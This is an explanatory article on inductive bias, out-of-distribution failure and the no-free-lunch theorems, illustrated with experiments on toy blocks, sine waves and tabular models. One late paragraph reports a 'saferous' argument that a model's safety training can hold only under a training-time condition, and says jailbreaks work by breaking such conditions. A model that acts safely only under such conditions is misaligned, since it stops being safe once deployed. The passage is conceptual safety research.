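# How inductive biases limit the reliability of learned systems outside their training distribution

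## Training data, extrapolation and built-in assumptions

A machine learning program derives a rule from examples instead of having a programmer write it. An inductive bias is whatever leads the program to select one rule over another when both fit the examples. Every program that predicts anything new has one. The bias matters most on inputs unlike the examples, because the examples no longer constrain the rule there. Anyone who uses a learned system therefore has to decide whether it is reasonable to apply it to inputs that its training did not cover.

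Training starts from a set of examples, each pairing an input with the correct output. The training procedure adjusts numbers in the system, called weights, step by step until the system's outputs come close to the correct ones. The result is a rule that turns any input into an output, including inputs nobody thought of during training.

*Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995) gives a simple example in which a learner must predict which toy blocks will stay put on a table. Its first example is a small blue cube, which stays, and its second is a small red sphere, which rolls off. If the next block is a small blue sphere, a learner that goes by colour predicts that it will stay, while one that goes by shape predicts that it will roll. Both rules fit the first two examples. People know at once that the sphere will roll, but they know this from a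 lifetime of handling round objects, not from the two examples.

### What a test score covers

The training distribution is the population of inputs and outputs that the training examples come from. For the blocks, it might be the contents of one toy box. Developers usually train a system on a random part of their examples and score it on the rest. Because both parts come from the same box, the score is a fair estimate of how often the system will be right about other blocks from that box.

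A held-out score estimates only average performance on future data from the training distribution. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) measured how much models with similar held-out scores can differ on other data. They trained 50 image classifiers on the same photographs with the same procedure, changing only the random seed, which fixes chance elements of training such as the starting weights. On ordinary held-out photographs, the classifiers averaged 75.9% correct with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, so the test gave no real reason to prefer any of them. On heavily pixelated versions of the test photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation grew to 2.4 points.

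The fall in accuracy is unsurprising. The spread between classifiers is more of a problem for a buyer, because scores on clean photographs did not usefully predict which classifiers would do better on degraded ones (though with only 50 classifiers, a weak correlation could have gone undetected). D'Amour and colleagues found something similar in a system that detects diabetic eye disease. Ten versions of it, again differing only in random starting weights, varied more in accuracy on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. The comparison used only 287 images from the new camera type, but this kind of change happens whenever a clinic buys equipment.

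### Inputs from a different population

Data are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different population than the training examples. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) lists several causes, including that the original sample may have been unrepresentative or that conditions may have changed since it was collected. For example, a model that predicts electricity demand from past usage and weather can fail once the climate changes and renewable energy spreads.

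Under covariate shift, new kinds of input appear, but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. A green cube is new to the block learner, but it stays on the table like any other cube. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives a higher-stakes example, a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. Under semantic shift, new classes appear. A helium balloon would float away, so neither of the block learner's two possible answers, that it stays or that it rolls off, would be correct. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a fox shown to a classifier that knows only dogs and cats. A system can still answer correctly under covariate shift if its rule produces the right answer, but under semantic shift the best it can do is decline to answer.

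Definitions of semantic shift vary. Tamang and colleagues' formal definition also includes cases where familiar inputs acquire new correct answers, which the paper on safety assurance calls concept shift. For example, if the table is tilted far enough, the cubes slide off too, and inspecting the blocks would not reveal the change.

Extrapolation, a narrower term than OOD, means predicting for inputs outside the region the training data cover. If the toy box held equal numbers of cubes and spheres and the system now works in a factory that makes almost only spheres, its inputs come from a different distribution, but it doesn't have to extrapolate because each block is of a familiar kind. It would have to extrapolate for a cube half a metre wide if every training block was under ten centimetres.

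The giant cube lies outside the training range only if size is part of the input. If the learner receives only the shape of each block, the giant cube is the same as any other cube. Whether a prediction counts as extrapolation thus depends on how the input is represented. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, measured this effect on a regular wave. They trained a neural network on one full cycle of the wave and tested it on the next. When the input was position along the axis, the error was 0.3% inside the training range and 156% outside it. They gave an identical network the sine and cosine of the position instead, which repeat with every cycle. Its error was 0.3% in both places, because the inputs for the second cycle were the same as those for the first.

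Such a transformation is called a feature map. This one almost gives the network the answer, because the wave was itself a sine. The experiment shows how much a good representation can help, but not how researchers could find one for a process they do not yet understand.

### Why a learner needs a bias

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued, in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, that a learner without bias cannot go beyond its examples. By bias he meant any basis for choosing one generalisation over another, apart from agreement with the examples. The blocks illustrate his argument. With two colours, two shapes and one size, four kinds of block are possible, and the learner has seen two of them. Four rules agree with what it has seen: one goes by colour, one goes by shape, one has both unseen blocks staying, and one has both falling. Under two of these rules the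 blue sphere stays, and under the other two it falls. A learner that treats all four rules alike has no ground for either prediction, and one that only stores its examples makes no prediction. To predict what the blue sphere will do, a learner must favour some of the rules for a reason other than the examples, because all four fit the examples perfectly.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that a learner that picks up its preferences from earlier problems still faces the same gap between seen and unseen cases, because picking up those preferences is also learning. The no-free-lunch theorems make this point exact by proving that no learner beats chance on unseen inputs when all possible rules are weighted equally.

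When training data fits two rules equally well, different networks can learn different rules. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to judge strings of parentheses. One possible rule accepts a string if it has as many closing as opening parentheses. A stricter rule also requires proper nesting, so that nothing closes before it opens. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same sort. Li and colleagues then tested them on strings with equal counts but improper nesting. One group of networks accepted nearly all of these strings, consistent with the counting rule, and another group mostly rejected them, consistent with the nesting rule. A few judged them by the first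 symbol alone, a shortcut they did not use on familiar strings.

A learner's hypothesis class is the set of rules it can represent or is set up to consider. If the block learner records only size and colour, the shape rule lies outside its class, and it cannot learn that rule from any number of blocks. The learner also needs an order of preference among the rules in its class, such as simpler rules first. When a designer expresses that preference as probabilities over rules before seeing any data, it is called a prior.

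The choice of model class can matter more than a large increase in training data. *TabularMath* (2026) tested TabPFN, a foundation model for tables (a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks), on tables of numbers computed from school mathematics problems. Increasing the number of example rows from 32 to 2,048 raised its accuracy from 16% to 62% on randomly held-out rows, but only from 3% to about 8% on OOD rows, after a peak of 10.5%. With at most 128 example rows, TabPFN scored 39.5% on held-out rows and a plain quadratic formula scored 42%, but on OOD rows TabPFN scored 7.8% and the quadratic 38%. Quadratics suit school arithmetic and would do badly on a process with a different shape.

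That caveat holds for biases in general. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, point out that Mitchell's argument shows that some bias is needed, but not which one. Among the rules that fit the examples, one always gets every new case wrong, and a learner biased toward that rule does worse than one that makes no prediction. They describe both inductive bias and prejudice against groups of people as unequal treatment, of possible rules in the first case and of people in the second. A preference for the shape rule is therefore not prejudice, and it is not arbitrary if it rests on knowledge of how round objects behave.

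### Where bias enters a modern system

Few designers write their assumptions down. Most assumptions arrive with choices that somebody made for speed or convenience, or because everyone else makes them.

- Architecture is the layout of the network. Convolutional networks, long the standard for images, combine neighbouring pixels first and respond to a pattern in the same way wherever it appears, as Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, explain. Small details count as well. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, changed only the activation functions of small transformers, the simple curves that the network applies to its internal signals. Curves tuned on mathematics questions did worse than the standard ones on ordinary prose and code. Whether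 this persists in much larger models is open.
- The optimiser is the procedure that adjusts the weights. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that it affects what kind of solution training ends in, and not only how fast. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) makes the same case for financial forecasting, where the choice of optimiser can decide which rule emerges even when test errors are statistically indistinguishable.
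- Initialisation is the choice of starting weights. Bencomo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network with specially prepared starting weights learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples, where the same architecture normally needed about 20,000. In their own tests on 430 networks, prepared weights shrank or removed the differences between architectures, which suggests that architecture gets more credit than it deserves. Yet every architecture failed on tasks far from those used in the preparation.
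- Pretraining data are the broad data a model learns from before its final task. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained small transformers on geometric facts about 5,175 cities and then taught them a new task about angles, using cities from the Americas or from the rest of the world but never both together. If pretraining had also kept the two groups apart, no run got more than about 20% of the mixed questions right. With mixed pretraining the results ran from 7% to 50% across 278 networks that differed only in their random seeds.
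- Data augmentation adds altered copies of the examples and leaves the answers unchanged. Painting the cube red and the sphere blue, and recording the same outcomes as before, would rule out the colour rule. It also builds in the claim that paint makes no difference.
- Input format can carry an assumption with no retraining at all. On the wave described above, Aguilar and colleagues found that TabPFN's error outside the training range was 226% with plain positions and 0.1% with sines and cosines. The weights were the same both times.
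- An explicit prior is the most open of these routes. TabPFN has one by design: *TS2TabPFN* (2026) describes it as an approximation to a calculation in which each possible rule counts according to its prior probability and to how well it accounts for the examples.

### What a "yes" rests on

Suppose a toymaker wants to use the block learner on blue spheres. The two examples alone do not justify a "yes", for the reason Mitchell gave. They do if the toymaker adds the claim that shape decides whether a block stays and colour is irrelevant. The examples are still needed, because the claim does not specify which shape stays.

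The toymaker should test some blue spheres instead. Testing would add them to the inputs that the evidence covers, but other inputs would remain uncovered. The toymaker would face the same decision with the next unfamiliar block, perhaps a cylinder, which stays or rolls depending on how it is put down.

The learner has to have the right assumption too, not just the toymaker. A perfect score on the first two blocks is no evidence that it does, because a learner that goes by colour would get the same score. The assumption also has to hold where the system will be used. Even a learner that goes by shape is wrong about cubes on the tilted table.

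## What the no-free-lunch theorems say about learning

In the toy-block example, four rules fitted the two observations, and they split evenly on whether the blue sphere would stay. Ebtekar and colleagues prove by counting that the same even split appears with any finite set of inputs and outputs.

### The counting proof

Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and a learner has seen the correct output for m of the inputs. A rule assigns an output to each input. To fit the examples, a rule must give the observed output for those m inputs, but it can give any of the k outputs for each of the other n − m inputs. So k^(n−m) rules fit the examples.

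Fixing the answer for one unseen input leaves n − m − 1 free choices, so k^(n−m−1) of the fitting rules give that answer. This count is the same for every answer, so each answer has an equal share, 1/k, of the fitting rules. For the blocks, n is 4, k is 2 and m is 2, so four rules fit, and two of them give each answer for an unseen block.

The proof applies to any learner. Whatever the learner predicts for the unseen input, it is right under 1/k of the rules that fit the examples. A cleverer algorithm cannot improve on this, because all these rules produce the same examples and therefore the same prediction. More data would leave fewer fitting rules, but the prediction for any input still unseen would be right under 1/k of those that remain.

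Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the theorem with arithmetic modulo 19, in which the numbers 0 to 18 wrap around like hours on a clock. A learner has to find a rule f that maps each of these 19 numbers to one of the 19. The training data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and the learner must predict f(0). Each of the 16 unobserved inputs could map to any of the 19 numbers, so 19^16 rules, about 288 quintillion, fit the data. About 15 quintillion of them give f(0) = 0, and exactly as many give each of the other 18 values.

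Most people would answer 0, because f(x) = x fits the data. So does this cubic:

f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

At 4, 8 and 11, one of the brackets is zero, so the cubic returns x. At 0, the brackets multiply to −352, and adding 19² = 361 gives f(0) = 9.

The cubic looks contrived, and learning theory gives a reason to distrust it. A good fit within a small class of functions is less likely to be luck. Modulo 19 there are 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. Nineteen of them pass through the three points, one for each possible value of f(0), so a fit within this class does not narrow down f(0). There are only 361 straight lines, and just one passes through the points.

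But the cubic also belongs to a small class, the 361 rules of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. A learner that fitted either this class or straight lines to the first two observations would have predicted the third correctly. Ebtekar and colleagues admit that they built the second class around the cubic. That is a fair objection to how the class was chosen, but the two classes can't be distinguished by size alone. The usual measures of a class's flexibility don't help either, because they don't change when the same arbitrary function is added to every rule in the class. A general preference for low-degree polynomials is no safer, because they fit some easily described rules very badly, such as rounding each number down to a multiple of ten.

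### Predicting without a preference

One way to avoid favouring any rule is to use a uniform prior, which gives all 19^19 possible rules the same probability before any data arrive. Each observation eliminates the rules that don't fit, and the remaining rules stay equally probable. Every value of f(0) has probability 1/19 at the start, still has probability 1/19 after three observations, and would even after 18. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) gives a starker example, in which a learner with a uniform prior sees a million 1s in a row and still gives even odds that the next symbol is a 0.

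Another way is to pick one of the fitting rules at random. This learner gives a definite value for f(0), with no sign that the value is a guess, and is right one time in 19. It could check its rule on held-out inputs and pick again whenever the rule fails. With five held-out inputs, it would need about 2.5 million attempts on average to find a rule that gets all five right. That rule would fit the training and held-out inputs perfectly, but its answers at the remaining 11 inputs would still be random. The five correct answers are weak evidence that the rule is right elsewhere, because the learner kept picking rules until one passed.

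### Wolpert's average and the textbook's worst case

Two different results go by the name "no free lunch". The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert proved the better-known one in the 1990s. As Wolpert (2021) restates it in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, every learning algorithm has the same expected error on inputs outside its training set when that error is averaged over all possible target rules with equal weight. With two possible answers, the error is 50%. He leaves out the training inputs because a learner can get those right by memorizing the answers.

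In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) describe someone who eats oatmeal on three mornings and guesses each time, from the previous days, whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of guessing. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one. This holds for both a method that expects past results to continue and one that always expects a change.

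*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) applies the result to cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing among algorithms by their scores on held-out data. It compares this with "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the algorithm with the worst score. The two do equally well when averaged over all possible rules. Wolpert expects scientists to keep using cross-validation, but argues that their preference for it depends on an assumption about how real problems relate to the candidate algorithms, and that nobody has managed to write that assumption down.

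According to a summary of the theorems by the Santa Fe Institute, where Wolpert works, one algorithm can be slightly better than another in most circumstances and still have the same average performance if it is far worse in the rest.

The other result, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald take from a standard textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, involves no averaging. For every learner, there is a task on which its expected error is above one quarter, even when its sample is as large as half the possible inputs. Some other learner makes no errors on the same task. This version counts errors over all inputs, including those in the training set. It is also much weaker than Wolpert's, because the task on which a learner does badly might never come up, and the learner could still do well on every problem that anyone will ever meet.

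Most of the dispute over Wolpert's version concerns the equal weights. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite an early criticism that equal weighting describes a universe in which learning is impossible, so unsurprisingly all learners tie there. Wolpert replies that he uses the uniform average as a mathematical tool, not as a claim about the world. He adds that we can know the real world is not uniform without knowing which algorithm suits it. He also proves a version that averages over all possible priors, in which an algorithm that does better than another under some priors must do worse under others.

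Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, objects that this reintroduces the uniform prior one level up. If every possible bias of a coin is equally likely, the chance of heads on the next toss is one half, as it is for a fair coin. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the burden of proof lies with Wolpert, since he has given no reason for weighting all problems equally.

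Critics are right that nobody has a good reason to give all possible target functions equal weight. But a narrower part of Wolpert's argument still holds. Anyone who rejects equal weights and then recommends an algorithm is relying on some other weights, and needs a reason for them.

### Learning the bias from earlier tasks

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the same theorem applies when a learner looks for such a reason in experience. This approach, called meta-learning or learning to learn, tries to infer from many past problems which kinds of rule tend to be true.

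Suppose each toy box follows one of the 16 possible rules for its four kinds of block. The learner has seen every kind of block tested in 1,000 boxes, and shape decided the outcome in every box. If we number the rules from 1 to 16, the learner's experience is a list of 1,000 identical numbers, and predicting how the next box behaves means predicting the next number. This is the original problem again, with boxes as the inputs and rule numbers as the outputs. Of all the possible lists that start with those 1,000 numbers, exactly one in 16 has the shape rule's number next.

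In general, if the learner has fully seen m of N problems, k^((N−m)n) possible lists of rules fit what it has seen. Each of the k^n possible rules for the next problem appears in an equal share of these lists.

The no-free-lunch argument also applies to evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed rule for turning one number modulo 19 into another. Every day the environment presents a number, and only the creatures whose rule returns that same number survive. After days with 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors get those three right. Whether they do better than chance on a new number on the fourth day depends on which rules the first generation had. If it had every possible rule in equal proportions, only one in 19 of them survives that day. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that real evolution did better because simple molecular machinery arises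 more often than complicated machinery, so the starting population was never uniform.

*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) traces this regress to the philosophers David Hume and Nelson Goodman. Hume argued that past experience cannot justify the assumption that the future will resemble the past, because any such argument already relies on that assumption. Goodman added that we must also choose the respects in which we expect the future to resemble the past. Similarly, any procedure for checking whether a set of assumptions is adequate relies on further assumptions.

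Foundation models also need assumptions, despite the amount of data they have learned from. Pretraining can give a model a useful bias for a new task, but only if the new task resembles the old ones in the relevant respects, which the pretraining data cannot establish.

### Justifying an algorithm relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that every learner needs a bias, but reject the conclusion that all learning algorithms are equally unjustified. In the theorems, an algorithm takes in data and returns a rule. Many standard algorithms also take in a model, which here means a hypothesis class or prior chosen by the user. The model contains the user's assumptions, so it is reasonable to ask whether the algorithm makes good use of whatever model it receives.

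Some learning algorithms provably do almost as well as the best option available to them. Empirical risk minimisation picks the rule in a class that makes the fewest errors on the training examples. If the class contains F rules and there are n examples, its expected error exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most √(ln F / (2n)). With 10,000 examples, this bound is 2.6 percentage points for a million rules and only 3.7 points for a trillion. The opposite algorithm, which picks the rule with the most training errors, converges just as reliably on the worst rule in the class. Cross-validation has a similar guarantee relative to the algorithms it chooses among, while anti-cross-validation, which picks the algorithm with the highest validation error, tends towards the worst of them. To Sterkenburg and Grünwald, it seems an aberration to call both members of such a pair equally justified.

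These guarantees are compatible with Wolpert's theorem. If the correct answers are assigned at random, nearly every rule in a modest class is wrong about half the time. The best rule is then hardly better than the worst, so finding it doesn't help. The guarantee is useful only if the class contains a good rule.

This argument leaves the user to justify the model, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge. Any justification will rest on earlier inferences with their own assumptions, which eventually leads back to Hume's problem. This may matter less in practice, because an engineer can more easily defend the claim that a bridge sensor responds linearly to load than the claim that nature is uniform. With deep networks, however, it is often unclear what the engineer should defend because, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald note, the method and the model are hard to separate.

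The guarantees also assume that the training examples and the later inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution, and this assumption matters more for extrapolation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that it can be relaxed, but not far.

### Evidence that real data are simple

Goldblum and colleagues challenge the equal weighting of all possible problems. They argue that real problems come overwhelmingly from a small, highly structured subset, and that neural networks favour the same subset.

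The structure in a string of data can be measured by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of a million 1s has a very short program. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. At most about one in 500,000 strings of a given length can be shortened by 20 bits or more, and each further bit halves that limit. A uniform average over all possible problems is therefore almost entirely an average over problems without any pattern.

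Real data are much more compressible than uniformly random data. Goldblum and colleagues used an ordinary compression program to reduce a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes. After they randomly shuffled the data, the same program reduced it only to 837 megabytes. The probability that uniformly random data would compress as well as the original is below 1 in 10 to the power of 1.29 billion. They also compressed the correct answers in labelled datasets by storing a trained network that predicts the answers, along with corrections for its errors. For most of the tables they tried, and for two standard image collections, this took less space than the plain list of answers.

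A second group of experiments tested whether a network's bias carries over to fields the network was not designed for. Goldblum and colleagues took tables on subjects such as advertisement clicks and airline delays, turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per feature, and trained a convolutional network on the pictures. The network's emphasis on neighbouring pixels does not help with such data, but the network still predicted well. A bound on its error, calculated from its training error and compressed size, was close to the measured test error, which suggests that a preference for simple rules explains most of the success.

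For their third line of evidence, they generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i, and measured the probability that GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, assigned to each sequence. The probability fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula that produces the sequence, and the larger versions of GPT-3 were more strongly biased towards simple sequences than the small ones.

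GPT-3's preference for simple strings could have come from its training text, so they also tested its predecessor, GPT-2, with random weights and no training. They measured a binary string's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition. Among strings of ten symbols, untrained networks produced simple ones far more often than chance. With 100 symbols the effect almost vanished, as random strings had an average complexity of 98.36 and strings from untrained networks about 98.00. After training, the averages were between 46 and 61, depending on the size of the model. With 100,000 strings per model, even the small difference before training is statistically significant, but on this measure nearly all of the preference came from training.

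The combined evidence shows that equal weights do not describe the problems people work on. It gives weaker support to the claim that networks have the right bias before they see any data. Goldblum and colleagues also say that experiments cannot prove that the pattern holds for all datasets and models.

Ebtekar and colleagues agree with most of this and also ask what complexity is measured relative to, and why the next dataset should have low complexity. The evidence that it will consists of past datasets, and the meta-learning version of the theorem applies to an argument from past datasets as much as to any other.

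### Short programs and available information

One response to the no-free-lunch theorems starts from Solomonoff induction, a prediction method Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It combines the predictions of every possible computer program, giving more weight to shorter programs. A program of L bits starts with a weight of about 2^−L, so each additional bit halves its starting weight. As data arrive, programs that predicted them well gain weight and the others lose it.

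The method has a guarantee that needs no assumption about the data. The guarantee is stated in log loss, the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability a forecast gave to what happened. A forecast that gave the outcome 50% loses one bit, and one that was certain and right loses nothing. Because the mixture contains every program with its starting weight, its total loss can exceed that of any L-bit program by at most about L bits. Over a million yes-or-no forecasts, the mixture therefore loses at most about a thousandth of a bit more per forecast than a 1,000-bit program.

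This helps little if the best rival is an enormous program. A good weather model, for example, draws on centuries of physics and would take a very long program to write from scratch. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore measure length relative to the information a learner already has, which they call its vantage point. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but the instruction "text of Hamlet" is enough for a reader who has a copy. Similarly, a program that can fetch existing software, models and datasets may need only a few lines of its own.

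With this change, they prove that a rival can beat Solomonoff induction by a wide margin only if the rival's code contains information about the data that the learner lacked. They also prove that no short program can reliably create such information, even with random numbers. For example, a program containing next year's football results would easily win at predicting them, but nobody could reliably write that program this year.

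The modulo-19 example shows how the preference works. A learner can easily write a program that settles on f(x) = x after the single observation f(4) = 4. But a program that picks out the cubic before seeing all three observations would have to contain information equivalent to those observations.

This reply draws partly on Schurz, who defends a method called meta-induction. It tracks the past success of every prediction method it has access to and gives more weight to those that have done well. In the long run it does at least as well as the best of them, whatever the data, though it can fall slightly behind in the short run. Wolpert accepts the mathematics but considers the guarantee weak for real science, where researchers compare only a few theories at a time and seldom change them. Meta-induction also needs prompt feedback on whether each prediction was right, which deployed systems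 often don't get on unfamiliar inputs.

Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their result. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, and the evidence that current networks approximate it is preliminary. The guarantee also holds only for log loss, which lets a forecaster hedge. If the method must commit to 0 or 1 each time, there is a sequence on which it is always wrong, even though one of "always 0" and "always 1" would be right at least half the time. Most importantly, the theorem guarantees only that no method within the learner's reach would have predicted much better, and all of them may predict badly.

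### The theorems and general intelligence

The no-free-lunch theorems apply to people as well as machines. A person who guesses f(0) is right under one in 19 of the rules that fit, just as a machine is. If that ruled out general intelligence in machines, it would rule it out in people too. People sometimes cite the theorems as proof that general intelligence is impossible, or that every problem needs its own specially designed learner, but neither conclusion follows.

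The no-free-lunch theorems concern performance across all possible problems, not just the ones people care about. Nearly all possible problems are patternless, and a system that did no better than chance on those could still be excellent at physics, law and cooking. Solomonoff induction is a single fixed method that competes with every computable predictor, within the limits just described. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the theorems should not be used to argue against automating machine learning or science.

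They also tested the idea that each dataset needs its own learner. GoogLeNet, a small image network, scored 93.8% on a small collection of photographs and 69.8% on a large one. ViT, a bigger network, scored 72.0% and 81.1% on the same collections. A weighted combination that favoured GoogLeNet unless ViT suited the data better scored 93.9% and 81.1%, matching the better network each time. On a third collection, the combination scored about three points below GoogLeNet.

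Present systems have limits, but showing them requires arguments separate from the no-free-lunch theorems. For example, Goldblum and colleagues mention that transformers spend a bounded amount of computation on each input, so they cannot implement some short programs. This limit follows from the transformer architecture.

### Simple in which language?

The replies of Goldblum and colleagues and of Ebtekar and colleagues both depend on simplicity, but the length of a description depends on the language. In ordinary algebra f(x) = x is shorter than the cubic, but the cubic would be shorter in a language that had a one-letter name for it and no short way to write x alone. Any prior amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language that gives short names to the rules the prior favours.

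The standard defence is that translating between two languages adds a fixed number of bits, however long the data are. Those bits become negligible with enough data, but with three observations they can determine the predictions. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that, for sequences of any given finite length, one can choose a language that gives Solomonoff induction almost any prior.

They respond by including the available languages in the vantage point. A learner with access to algebra, Python and English can use whichever describes a rule most briefly, but it would first have to define a perverse language. This is a sensible account of why people answer 0 and not 9. Simplicity is therefore relative to what the learner has available, so two learners with different background information can reasonably extrapolate in different ways, and neither has any assurance of being right.

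### Simple rules on unfamiliar inputs

Even if everyone agreed on a language, a preference for simple rules could still fail outside the training range. Suppose the true rule is to round down to a multiple of ten, and the learner has seen only inputs from 0 to 9. Every output was 0, so the simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which gets a perfect score on any held-out inputs from the same range. For inputs from 10 to 18 the correct output is 10, so the learner is wrong on all nine. Both rules are simple, and the learner chose the simplest one that fit its data, as Goldblum and colleagues would want. The two rules agree everywhere in the training range, so no test confined to that range could have revealed the problem.

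Goldblum and colleagues themselves distinguish between the existence of problems that a learner handles badly and the failure of a trained model on out-of-distribution inputs, and their argument concerns the first. Their mathematical bounds assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the examples. For instance, they calculate that if someone chose among 100 million models using 20,000 held-out examples, the chosen model's error on new data would, with 99% probability, be within 3.4 percentage points of its held-out error. This guarantee does not extend to data from a new camera or a changed climate.

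Ebtekar and colleagues suggest diagnosing such failures by asking whether Solomonoff induction, an ideal form of induction, would make the same mistake given the same information. For example, some image classifiers tell water birds from land birds by the background, and fail when a water bird stands on land. If Solomonoff induction would avoid this mistake, a better general algorithm might too. If it would not, the training data support the background rule as well as they support a rule based on the bird itself, and the developers need to supply more data or an explicit assumption. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, so this comparison can frame the question but cannot yet serve as a test.

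Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI safety, using the invented word "saferous", which is modelled on a puzzle of Goodman's. A response is saferous if it is safe while a particular condition holds and dangerous once it doesn't. The condition can be any that holds throughout training and fails in deployment. Every safe response in the training data is also saferous, so the same training could have taught a language model either property. They think most jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, can be understood as ways of making such a condition fail.

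## What tests inside and just outside the training range can show

The rule "always 0" and the rule that rounds down to a multiple of ten give identical answers for inputs from 0 to 9. Rules that agree only roughly can also be hard to tell apart, because noise in real measurements hides small differences. Aguilar and colleagues call two rules observationally equivalent if the square root of their average squared difference over the training distribution is at most some tolerance ε. The definition doesn't limit how much the rules differ elsewhere.

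### A wave and a polynomial

Their main example compares the sine wave with this polynomial:

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880

The polynomial is the first five terms of the Taylor series of the sine, an infinite sum that equals the sine exactly. Between −π and π, the typical difference between the two curves is 0.0016, about 0.2% of the typical size of the sine. The sine is 0 at π, 2π and 3π, but the polynomial is 0.007 at π, 11.9 at 2π and about 796 at 3π.

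Aguilar and colleagues used the sine wave to compare plain positions with sines and cosines as inputs. They trained on −π to π and tested on π to 3π. They also tried TimesFM, a forecasting model whose weights also stayed fixed, alongside the network and TabPFN, and scored every prediction against both the polynomial and the sine. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the average size of the correct values, so a model that always predicted 0 would score 100%.

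| Model and input | Inside the range | Outside, scored against the sine | Outside, scored against the polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, plain position | 0.3% | 156% | 101% |
| Network, sine and cosine | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| TabPFN, plain position | 0.2% | 226% | 101% |
| TabPFN, sine and cosine | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| TimesFM, past values only | not given | 8.9% | 99.8% |
| TimesFM, sine and cosine added | not given | 1.0% | 99.8% |

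Outside the training range, the network with plain positions followed neither curve and did worse than always predicting 0. The last column shows the risk of using sine-cosine inputs, which build in the assumption that the process repeats. If the polynomial had been the true process, the network that looks nearly perfect here would have been almost completely wrong.

TimesFM seems to have learned a similar assumption in pretraining. When Aguilar and colleagues gave it values from the polynomial, it still continued them as a wave, with an error of 9.5% against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial that produced the data. A method that searches for short polynomial formulas had the opposite bias. It continued the polynomial perfectly, but its error on the sine was over 9,999%.

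### A power law and an exponential

The second pair of rules is x² and 4^(x−1), with training inputs between 1 and 2. Both rules give 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2. At x = 1.5, the first gives 2.25 and the second gives 2. At x = 10, the first gives 100 and the second gives 262,144.

The output representation matters here as well as the input representation. Taking the logarithm of both input and output turns a power law such as x² into a straight line, while an exponential needs only the logarithm of the output. With 150 noisy points from x², a straight line fitted to both logarithms had an error of 3.2% between 2 and 10, and one fitted to the logarithm of the output alone had an error of over 9,999%. With data from the exponential, the fit using both logarithms had an error of 99.8%, and the fit using only the output logarithm had an error of 12.8%.

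In-range error helped somewhat in this case. On the x² data, the correct straight line had an error of 1.0% inside the range, and the wrong one had an error of 3.2%. But a neural network with plain inputs had an error of only 1.2% inside the range and 85% outside it.

Changing only the format of the data changed which rule TimesFM followed. When the input and output of the x² data were both in logarithms, its forecast was within 28% of x². When only the output was in logarithms, its forecast was within 21% of the exponential and differed from x² by more than 9,999%.

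Even with both logarithms, TabPFN's error on x² was 85%. Sines and cosines turn new positions into ones like those seen in training, but logarithms only bring them closer. After the transformation, the training inputs run from 0 to 0.69, while the test inputs go up to 2.30. In *From Tables to Time*, Hoo, Müller and colleagues (2025) trace this weakness to TabPFN's pretraining. Its developers split each practice table at random into examples and questions, so the correct answers usually lay within the range of the examples. Pretraining therefore rarely required TabPFN to predict values beyond that range. When Hoo and colleagues gave it 800 points of a steadily rising series, it failed to continue the rise over the next 200.

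TabPFN did much better on repeating patterns, as long as the inputs identified each point in the cycle. With sin(t) as its only input, it could not reproduce the faster wave sin(2t). sin(t) has the same value at t and π − t, but sin(2t) has opposite values at those points, so the same input would need two different outputs. TabPFN reproduced the wave once cos(t) was added as an input, because cos(t) differs between the two points.

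### Many models with the same score

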